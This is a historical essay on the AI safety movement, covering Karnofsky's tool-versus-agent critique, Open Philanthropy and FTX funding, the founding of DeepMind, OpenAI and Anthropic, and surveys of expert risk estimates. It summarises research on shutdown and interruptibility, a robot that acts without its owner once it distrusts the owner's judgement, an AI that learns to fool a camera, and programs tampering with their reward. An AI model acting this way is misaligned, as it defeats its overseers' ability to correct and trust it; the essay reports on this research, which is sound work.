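1. **A friendly machine would still be extremely dangerous.** Suppose 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that its goals were safe. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent if someone then switched it on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. Cryptographers, for instance, keep finding mistakes in proofs that a system is secure. The machine might also have the right goals but a mistaken picture of the world.
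2. **AI does not need goals of its own.** Google Maps compares routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky called such a program a tool, and a program that carries out its own plan an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some result. The tool then explains its answer, while the agent acts on it, and programmers can choose which of these happens. By ignoring tools, he argued, the institute was encouraging a more dangerous design.
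3. **The scenario depends on many uncertain steps.** AI might improve gradually, and specialised programs might change the world so much that early theories became useless. He put the chance that the institute's idea of friendliness would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant at over 90 per cent. Some of its work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were just as serious. He thought few impressive people had endorsed its arguments. Its supporters named Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement in which either man agreed with the institute's specific views, and both seemed to disagree with them. He thought the staff believed they were unusually rational but had achieved little to prove it. They also spent a lot of time on essays and on training people to reason better. He considered the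 theft a major failure of hiring or financial control.

Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation because the stakes were so high. Karnofsky rejected this argument and pointed out that the institute's leaders did too. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to set their money aside until better organisations existed.

Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of the organisation. Yudkowsky replied that a badly specified tool could go wrong in much the same way as a badly specified agent, and that making a tool safe was not much easier. Another commenter pointed out that people might follow a tool's complicated plan without understanding what it would do. A systems administrator added that he routinely turned programs that answer questions into programs that act, to save himself work.

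The systems administrator described what later happened better than Karnofsky did. Companies first sold chatbots that answered questions, then let them browse the web, run code and finish long tasks alone. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of rivals, but he argued that anyone so reckless would ignore theories of friendliness anyway. That is still a fair objection to safety research that nobody has a reason to use.

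### Why he changed his mind

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, grew out of GiveWell. Its main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risk from advanced AI much more seriously, and gave the details in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

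In 2012, experts' silence had been one of his strongest reasons for doubt. He had assumed that an important subject would have recognised experts, and that if they did not endorse the institute, they probably had good counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. He thought the most likely counterargument was his own distinction between tools and agents.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Many of their colleagues were uninterested in the danger or afraid of seeming unserious, but had no particular reason for dismissing it. Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because its message was close to what the Singularity Institute had been saying for years. Instead it drew a lot of praise. Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky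 saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools.

The Puerto Rico conference convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no academic field was responsible for the subject, so he could infer very little from the lack of endorsements.

He also had technical reasons for thinking that building tools rather than agents was less likely to work, though he still saw some potential in it. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can, might make an agent easier to build than a tool. His 2012 argument had also assumed that a tool could show its reasoning clearly, but neural networks are hard to inspect.

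In May 2016, Karnofsky argued for funding work on risks from advanced AI, judging the cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. He focused on "transformative AI", defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of this within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall but possible enough to matter, given the stakes. Few funders were working on the problem, and researchers had begun to identify technical questions they could study straight away, such as how to stop a program from tampering with its own reward signal.

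Before committing money, Open Philanthropy asked to speak to 35 AI researchers and spoke to 25. It tried to include sceptics, but met fewer strong ones than it expected. A few prominent researchers it thought might be very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably made the field look less sceptical than it was. Karnofsky worried that his advisers and the effective altruism community were an "echo chamber".

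In changing his mind, he showed that he was willing to give up a position he had defended in public. But the change, like his earlier doubt, was based largely on how experts reacted. The lack of a good published counterargument in 2015 was a reason to take the danger seriously, but it could not show how large the danger was.

### Open Philanthropy's AI grants

The table gives approximate totals from the foundation's grant records, in millions of dollars. Each grant appears in full under the year it was awarded, even if the foundation paid it over several years.

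| Year | AI grants | Included in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | Its share of the Future of Life Institute's competition |
| 2016 | 6.6 | 5.6 for Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley |
| 2017 | 43.2 (13.2 without OpenAI) | 30 for OpenAI |
| 2018 | About 4 | The first fellowships for doctoral students in AI |
| 2019 | About 62 | 55 for a new think tank at Georgetown University |
| 2020 | About 14 | 7.7 for MIRI |
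| 2021 | About 82 | 39 more for the Georgetown think tank |
| 2022 | About 72 | 14.5 for projects on aligning deep learning systems |

That comes to about $285 million, or $255 million without OpenAI. These figures leave out some relevant spending because Open Philanthropy filed its 2018 grant to the Oxford institute under global catastrophic risks in general, and much of its spending on recruitment under the growth of effective altruism.

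Single grants cause large swings in the yearly totals. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the totals for 2015 to 2021 and found an average rise of $9.3 million a year at 2020 prices. But the line explained only 42 per cent of the variation, so it is a poor guide to the foundation's spending in any particular year.

Daniel Dewey, who had been one of the Oxford institute's first AI safety researchers, ran the programme. Dewey's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) divided the subject into misalignment and the strategic risks from how governments and companies react to AI. Grants to Russell's centre fit the first category, and grants to the Georgetown think tank fit the second. The foundation also funded doctoral training, and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists about $7.5 million for the four classes of fellows from 2019 to 2022.

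According to *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy valued its partnership with OpenAI more than the research its grant would fund. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and the foundation offered $10 million a year for three years for its general work. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance. OpenAI was then a non-profit that spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. The foundation reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading developer would have much more influence than groups that worked only on safety.

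Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made it harder for outsiders to trust the judgement behind the decision, though they do not show that it was wrong. The foundation also said it could not easily explain its full reasoning in public.

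Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, and the records support this. He argued that the main benefit to OpenAI was the public approval of a funder known for its concern about AI. OpenAI later said it had received roughly $135 million in donations as a non-profit, so the grant made up more than a fifth of the total.

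It is uncertain how much difference the grant made. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion among effective altruists, one participant who had consulted Karnofsky and messages from the time was sure that OpenAI would have started without the grant, since it already existed. He thought that without it OpenAI would probably have had to raise money and create its profit-making arm sooner. Another asked whether OpenAI might have run short of money before it was successful enough to attract Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in 2019.

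### The FTX Future Fund

A second very large donor appeared in February 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund. They said it might give away up to $1 billion that year. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and Open Philanthropy, ran the fund.

By August the fund had named AI safety grants worth about $18.7 million. The total may have been about $32 million, including money that it let other people distribute. Bankman-Fried's companies also invested about $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, far more than the fund gave to safety research.

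In September the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it that its main assumptions about AI were wrong. The fund shut down before judging the entries.

FTX ran out of money to repay its customers and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some researchers had taken jobs or hired people, relying on money the fund had promised. Others had already been paid and faced the possibility that FTX's creditors would demand the money back. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

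Open Philanthropy invited recipients who had lost their funding to apply for help, but paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it decided how much stricter to be. Moskovitz also had less to give, because much of his fortune was in shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and those shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022.

### Whether the money followed the ideas

Researchers chose AI as a subject before the funding came, and the largest funder was unconvinced for years. Thiel seems to have supported the Singularity Institute without accepting its main argument, and the institute still warned about the technology he wanted to speed up.

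Earlier donors had nevertheless paid for much of what changed Karnofsky's mind. The Martin School supported Bostrom while he wrote his book, and Tallinn helped to found the organisation behind the Puerto Rico conference. A few million pounds and dollars in early gifts helped to attract hundreds of millions later. As far as the records show, nobody planned this, but it gave the first donors far more influence than the size of their gifts suggests.

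Funding had a clearer effect on methods. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because it had strong reservations about the institute's mathematical approach. Open Philanthropy reports that it raised this to $3.75 million over three years in 2017, after a respected machine learning researcher praised one of MIRI's results. By the end of 2022, MIRI had received only about 5 per cent of the foundation's AI money, while OpenAI and the Georgetown think tank had together received about 44 per cent. The $14.5 million programme in 2022 was specifically for work with deep learning systems. Researchers might have moved towards these systems anyway, because companies were building them, but those who did found it easier to get funding.

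Researchers could sometimes find money outside Open Philanthropy. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, roughly as much as Open Philanthropy had given it in five years. An unpopular approach could therefore survive if it had wealthy supporters of its own. Nanotechnology had no supporters on that scale. Open Philanthropy looked into it but did not make it a priority, and the few people still worried about molecular assemblers had little chance of building a field.

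The accounts also show that much depended on a few decisions. One source supplied 60 per cent of the money listed for Bostrom's institute before 2016. If the later grants are added at the exchange rates of the time, Open Philanthropy supplied about two-thirds of everything in the table for 2006 to 2018, though the institute never spent much of it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it preferred not to provide too high a proportion of any organisation's funding, but acknowledged that it was less comfortable with the proportion it provided to its other AI grantees than with the proportion it provided to OpenAI.

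In 2022 the two largest donors to AI safety were Open Philanthropy and the FTX fund, which may have supplied about 30 per cent of their combined funding for the field. Some groups relied on both. Redwood Research, a laboratory in Berkeley, received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year and $6.6 million from FTX. Critics argue that this dependence discourages researchers from disagreeing with their funders.

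## 2010 to 2022: From institutes to AI companies, universities and governments

Peter Thiel, one of the Singularity Institute's main donors, met DeepMind's founders through the institute and became one of the company's first investors. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk likewise funded both people who warned about advanced AI and companies trying to build it. Over the same years, people from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes presented these warnings at computer science conferences and to governments.

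### How three companies began

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and won a $10,000 prize for it from the Singularity Institute's Canadian arm. In August 2010 he and Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's annual conference in San Francisco. Hassabis has recalled hoping to meet Thiel at a party afterwards and getting his attention by talking about chess. Thiel's fund and Tallinn both invested in DeepMind. In a 2011 interview on the web forum LessWrong, Legg, whose company aimed to build AGI, ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

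By his own account, Hassabis had wanted to build thinking machines since he was a teenage chess player, and he had designed computer games and trained as a neuroscientist before he met these investors. Musk, who also invested in DeepMind, told CNBC in 2014 that he did so to keep an eye on AI rather than to make a profit.

The evidence of influence is clearest for OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ough quotes him calling Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. That May, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. They announced OpenAI in December. The email came out years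 later in Musk's lawsuit against the company, and it shows what Altman told a potential backer at the time.

Anthropic's founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, had worked at OpenAI. Tallinn led the company's first investment round of $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Anthropic said in 2023 that researchers need the most capable models to study how to make them safe. It also said it had held back its chatbot Claude in 2022 to avoid speeding up the competition, and released it once other companies had similar systems. Tallinn later expressed mixed feelings about his investment, because a company that cared about safety was still one more company building the technology.

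### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Émile Torres, who co-wrote a history of the field with Beard and has since become one of its sharpest critics, argued in Hendrix's podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came directly out of a movement that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres accepted that Google and Microsoft invested for profit, but thought that almost nobody would be talking about AGI without the movement's ideas.

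Altman similarly wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his emails and blog posts from 2015 make the claim about OpenAI believable. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 specialists, some named support for the leading AGI companies as one of the AI safety community's mistakes, though the interviewer warned that the sample might not be representative.

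Researchers at the Oxford institute had themselves studied why such a race might be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman described a model in which each team chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1:

1. If a team wins the race, *s* is the chance that its machine does not cause a disaster.
2. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus caution wins.
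3. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures how much it minds losing.
4. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead in skill by *d*. To overtake it, the second team must lower its own caution to just under *s* − *d*.
5. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* is greater than *d*/*e*.
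6. The leader can therefore afford no more caution than *d*/*e* without losing its place.

If *e*, which measures how much the teams mind losing, is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a new competitor cuts the lead to 0.2, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the teams then minded losing less, so that *e* fell to 0.4, the chance would return to 50 per cent. In this model, a new company makes the world safer only if it gets a long way ahead or makes its rivals less determined to win. But the model assumes that caution always slows a team down and that one team wins everything, and neither has to be true.

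The usual reply to the charge is that someone would have built these systems anyway. Torres's claim about AGI is hard to accept as it stands, because researchers have wanted to build machines with human-like abilities since the field's first meetings in the 1950s (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, *AI Development for the Public Interest*, 2021). Google had its own deep learning team by 2011, and its researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, because training such a model then took only a handful of graphics chips.

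That is a good answer to the claim that nobody would otherwise have invented the technology, but a weaker one to the claim that it arrived sooner. OpenAI spent heavily on larger models when most academics could not afford to. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to produce a rival.

Some research on safety also made AI more useful. In 2017, six researchers, including Paul Christiano, Legg, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, who had earlier spent time at Bostrom's institute, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person chose the better of two short clips about 900 times, and the program learned from these choices what the person wanted. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to language models, and people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT relied on the same method. Christiano has argued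 that the work brought commercial AI forward only modestly and taught researchers things they needed to know.

The documents show that fear of AI helped start OpenAI and Anthropic and helped DeepMind raise money. They do not show by how many months or years this sped up AI development. Whether the extra speed was worth it also depends on what these companies have done with their position. If Google had led alone, there would have been less competition but perhaps also less safety research.

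### The 2015 and 2017 conferences

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited about 80 people to a meeting in Puerto Rico. It excluded the press so that AI researchers could discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about news coverage. Afterwards it published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which thousands of people signed.

The letter did not mention extinction. An attached list of research topics ranged from unemployment and the law on self-driving cars to the control of superintelligent machines, so someone could sign the letter without accepting Bostrom's argument. The signatures were therefore weak evidence of what researchers believed about superintelligence, but the letter's broad scope made the subject easier to discuss at work.

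The institute held a larger conference at Asilomar in January 2017. The organisers collected principles from existing reports and asked participants for comments. Small groups then reworded the principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Altman, Hassabis and Musk were among those who endorsed the principles.

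Each of the 2017 Asilomar AI principles needed the support of at least 90 per cent of the conference's attendees, which favoured statements that everyone could follow without changing what they did. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had agreed on specific laboratory rules, and a public funder soon made similar rules a condition of its grants. Nobody had that power over AI companies in 2017. California's legislature endorsed the AI principles in 2018, but its resolution imposed no duties.

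### Safety research in computer science

Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. He thought designers should stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines that are unsure what people want and learn about it from people's behaviour. A paper by Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues shows why such a machine might let people switch it off.

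Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner blocks the action whenever it is bad, waiting is worth 6 on average. More generally, if the action's unknown value is *U*, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting at once, E[*U*], or of switching off, 0.

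The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice a fraction *m* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*m*, and the robot does better by acting alone once *m* exceeds 40 per cent. A robot that is certain what its owner wants also has no reason to wait, which is dangerous if it is wrong. Andrus and colleagues, several of them at Berkeley and one at Russell's centre, made the broader criticism that formal work in AI safety often assumed perfectly rational agents and addressed social questions only where humanity's survival was at stake.

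Researchers at the Oxford institute began publishing at AI conferences partly because, as Sandberg recalls, practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. In 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented a paper about robots that people sometimes have to interrupt. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or do more valuable work outside. If people carry it indoors whenever it rains, it may learn that going outside brings little reward and stay inside even on dry days. Armstrong and Orseau proved that one common learning method avoids this mistake because it estimates the value of the best available action rather than the value of what actually happened. Another method needs a small change to avoid it.

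This was a much narrower problem than controlling a superintelligence, but other researchers could check the proof. Later work used real language models. In 2021, Owain Evans and two colleagues published a test of 817 questions that popular misconceptions often lead people to get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

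By 2021, the main AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, regularly held workshops on AI safety, though Andrus and colleagues noted that the field still had no conference of its own.

### The Governance of AI Program

A safe design is of little use if companies or governments have reasons not to adopt it. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined the Oxford institute and started its Governance of AI Program. The program published a research agenda the next year and eventually became the institute's largest team.

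Its members studied particular countries and policies. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding, who translated Chinese documents that few Western analysts had read, compared national AI capabilities and gave China about half the score of the United States, at a time when many Americans believed that China was about to take the lead. Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. The expected cost to a company should be low, because it will probably never earn that much. No leading developer is known to have signed one in that form.

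The programme left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. Dafoe, who had built the programme, moved to DeepMind the same year and began advising a company the programme studied.

### Scanning the horizon

The Cambridge centre wanted to warn governments about technologies before they caused trouble. Its researchers used horizon scanning, a way of having a group search for developments that few people have noticed and agree on which matter most. It resembles the Delphi method but includes a meeting. In 2017, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues published one such exercise on biological engineering, which went roughly like this:

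1. The organisers recruited specialists from universities, companies and policy organisations, mostly in Britain and the United States.
2. Participants suggested developments that might have a large effect, which produced a list of 70.
3. Each participant scored the list privately, giving higher marks to issues that were both important and little known.
4. The organisers combined the scores into a shorter list, and participants looked into the issues before they met.
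5. They discussed each one at a workshop, where someone who knew the science could point out that an idea was impossible or already familiar.
6. They scored the issues again in private, and the top 20 became the published list.

The private scoring keeps the anonymity of a Delphi panel, and the discussion lets participants correct mistakes that would go unnoticed in a questionnaire. One of the 20 issues was technology for producing vaccines quickly against new diseases. By the end of 2020, health services were giving people mRNA vaccines against Covid-19.

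That was a good choice, but the whole list is hard to judge, because the participants did not attach a probability to each issue and a list of 20 broad topics will usually contain something that becomes important. The scoring also favours novelty, so a familiar danger such as nuclear war would get a low score however serious it was. An official can use horizon scanning to decide what to read about next, but not to decide where to spend most of the budget.

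### The malicious use report

In February 2017, people from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, OpenAI and several other organisations met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. A year later, 26 authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It covered roughly the next five years, a much shorter period than most of the institutes' work did.

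*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI could make existing attacks easier, make new ones possible and change what attacks are typically like. For example, a criminal who wants to trick a particular person into opening a harmful email has to research that person first. If a program can do the research and write the message, the criminal can send thousands of tailored emails with little more effort than it takes to send one. The report also discussed drones and automated propaganda, and recommended that AI researchers consider possible misuse before publishing, as computer security specialists do when they find a flaw.

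The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* credits its centre with changing international norms on the publication of AI research, but gives no evidence. The best candidate for such a change is OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to release only a small version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared misuse. Many researchers complained that the delay was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of harm. Two of the report's authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, worked at OpenAI, so the idea of restricting publication may have come from the company's staff rather than from the report.

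### Being heard and changing a decision

Sandberg names eight people from the Oxford institute who were invited to speak to the UK Parliament. They had plenty of access, but their influence is much harder to document.

| Contact with government | What followed |
|---|---|
| Bostrom spoke at the United Nations about AI in October 2015 | No UN rule or treaty that anyone has traced to it |
| Cambridge students and researchers helped to set up a parliamentary group on future generations | The group held meetings and helped to inspire a bill, which did not become law |
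| Toby Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office | The UN discussed existential risk in later reports |
| Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the UN in 2021 | The speech was about climate change, which was already government policy |
| The UK government wrote in its 2021 AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of unaligned AGI seriously | It put no limits on companies trying to build AGI |

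Retellings tend to make these events sound grander. Bostrom went to New York for a side event during the General Assembly's seventieth session, but Sandberg writes that Bostrom was invited to address the session itself, and Ough calls the visit a briefing to a committee.

In two other cases, research came closer to changing a decision. In 2021, researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere published *Future Proof*, which recommended, among other things, that the British government appoint a chief risk officer. A minister praised it, and in December 2022 the government announced a new head of resilience. The two jobs are similar, but a House of Lords committee had also called for reform, and Covid-19 had already shown ministers that the country was badly prepared.

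In the second case, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022. Researchers at the Georgetown think tank had recommended controls on this equipment. Jason Matheny, its founding director, had once worked at Bostrom's institute, and he and one of the think tank's chip specialists later had White House jobs. The restrictions were probably the most consequential AI policy of the period that people from this network had any connection to. But their stated purpose was to hold back China's military, and officials who had never heard of existential risk also supported them. Such controls might also make a race more hostile, which is a danger in the Oxford institute's own model.

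The institutes seem to have had more influence through their people than through their reports. Several of their junior researchers worked in government on secondment, and officials who later needed advice on AI knew whom to ask.

### How the field recruits

Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studies technology, asked how a fairly small group had become so well placed. She began the study at Princeton in 2022 with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. They started with the projects that the FTX Future Fund supported, then examined the websites, publications and competitions through which people entered the field, and Ahmed interviewed people in it. The five published the study in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

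Ahmed and co-authors concluded that several overlapping groups had become one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what is true. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the work, they identified four mechanisms that maintain this community. The examples below of forecasting, research and prizes come from the wider field.

- **Online community-building.** The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists jobs that it thinks will reduce risks from AI. In Overthink's *Episode 101*, a philosophy podcast, Ahmed said it had recommended AI safety as important, tractable and neglected, and had sent people to OpenAI and Anthropic. She thought the subject could no longer count as neglected.
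- **Forecasting.** On the website Metaculus, anyone can estimate when AGI will arrive. The site combines the answers into a single date, which journalists and researchers can then quote.
- **Research papers.** Members often post work online without peer review, and others build on it within days. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, published a long report this way. It imagined an AI that guards a diamond and might learn to fool the camera, and asked how to train it to report what it knows about the diamond rather than what the camera shows.
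- **Prize competitions.** The same centre then offered money for solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Someone without a degree in the subject could win, and the judges could spot people worth hiring.

These mechanisms support one another. A student might find the diamond problem on a forum, enter the competition, and use the prize to get a job that 80,000 Hours advertises. Each step is reasonable, but the people who set the problem, judge the answers and offer the jobs may all agree about what matters. As the Transformer article on insularity describes, these researchers escaped some of academia's burdens by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

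One limit of the study is that it started from FTX fund grants, which were convenient to use but lead to people who had already won a particular donor's approval. Ahmed told Overthink that most of her interviewees were very earnest, and that not all of them considered themselves effective altruists or longtermists. Some said they just liked the community. Their answers complicate the picture of a single community with shared moral beliefs.

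The researchers also did not compare AI safety with another young field. Economists and cancer researchers have job boards, prizes and close networks too, so the study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power. The issue's contributors reviewed one another's articles because the editors thought conventional reviewers discouraged criticism of the industry, so concerns about insular research apply to the study as well.

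*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study as a warning against trusting reputation too much, and notes that the study sets no minimum standards for research. The paper proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their claims so that outsiders can challenge them. That would help answer a question Ahmed and her colleagues left open, which is whether the community's beliefs are correct. Knowing whether people came to a belief through a job board or through peer review is not enough to tell whether it is true.

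## 2008 to 2026: Estimates of AI risk and their record

One way to test a community's beliefs is to check its predictions. Researchers have collected predictions about dangerous machines for more than fifty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but the dates of many shorter-term forecasts about AI have now passed.

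### Guesses at conferences

The Future of Humanity Institute asked participants at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the medians but not the number of respondents. The median estimate for the chance of human extinction from any cause was 19 per cent.

Participants seem to have expected an AI disaster to be extreme. They gave AI a 10 per cent chance of killing at least a million people, a 5 per cent chance of killing at least a billion, and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. For a natural pandemic, the figures were 60, 5 and 0.05 per cent.

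People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than other experts do. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much an audience can differ from the wider profession. Before an event at Harvard University, the audience put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 50.5 per cent on average. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2 per cent to a very similar question in 2023.

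Vincent Müller, a philosopher then at the Oxford institute, and Bostrom tried to survey a wider group in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of one by 2040. Respondents then assumed that such a machine would exist at some point and assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was an existential catastrophe.

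| Group | Answered | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 18% |

The overall figure depends heavily on who answered. Two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences organised or hosted by Müller or Bostrom's institute, and their average was nearly three times that of the most cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents by email to find out whether they were also sceptics, but only three replied, too few to tell.

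### Surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, reduced this problem by sending surveys to everyone it could reach who had published at leading AI conferences. It has done this four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
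|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

High-level machine intelligence has a stricter meaning here than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, because machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2016 entry in the last column covers "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Since then, AI Impacts has also asked how likely AI progress is to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and serious loss of human power. That question has no time limit and includes futures in which people survive but lose control.

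AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and got 2,052 replies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts kept 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the extinction question was 18.3 per cent, above the median of 10 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

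The main weakness is that most of those invited did not reply, and the response rate fell from 15 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were not worried about AI were less likely to open the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent.

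That is good evidence that the 2023 result did not come from people who were deeply worried about AI. But someone who has barely thought about a subject may write 5 per cent to mean "unlikely". The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In 2024 the median date for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date for when every occupation would be automated was 2098. The two dates should be close, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the timing. AI Impacts advises treating the answers as rough estimates.

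A researcher who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of ending human control may still worry more about other things. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of the 2024 respondents thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

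### Estimates by individuals

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, more than half of the total, and engineered pandemics came next at one in thirty. He gave nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each, and all natural dangers together one in ten thousand, well below the limits that researchers have derived from humanity's long survival.

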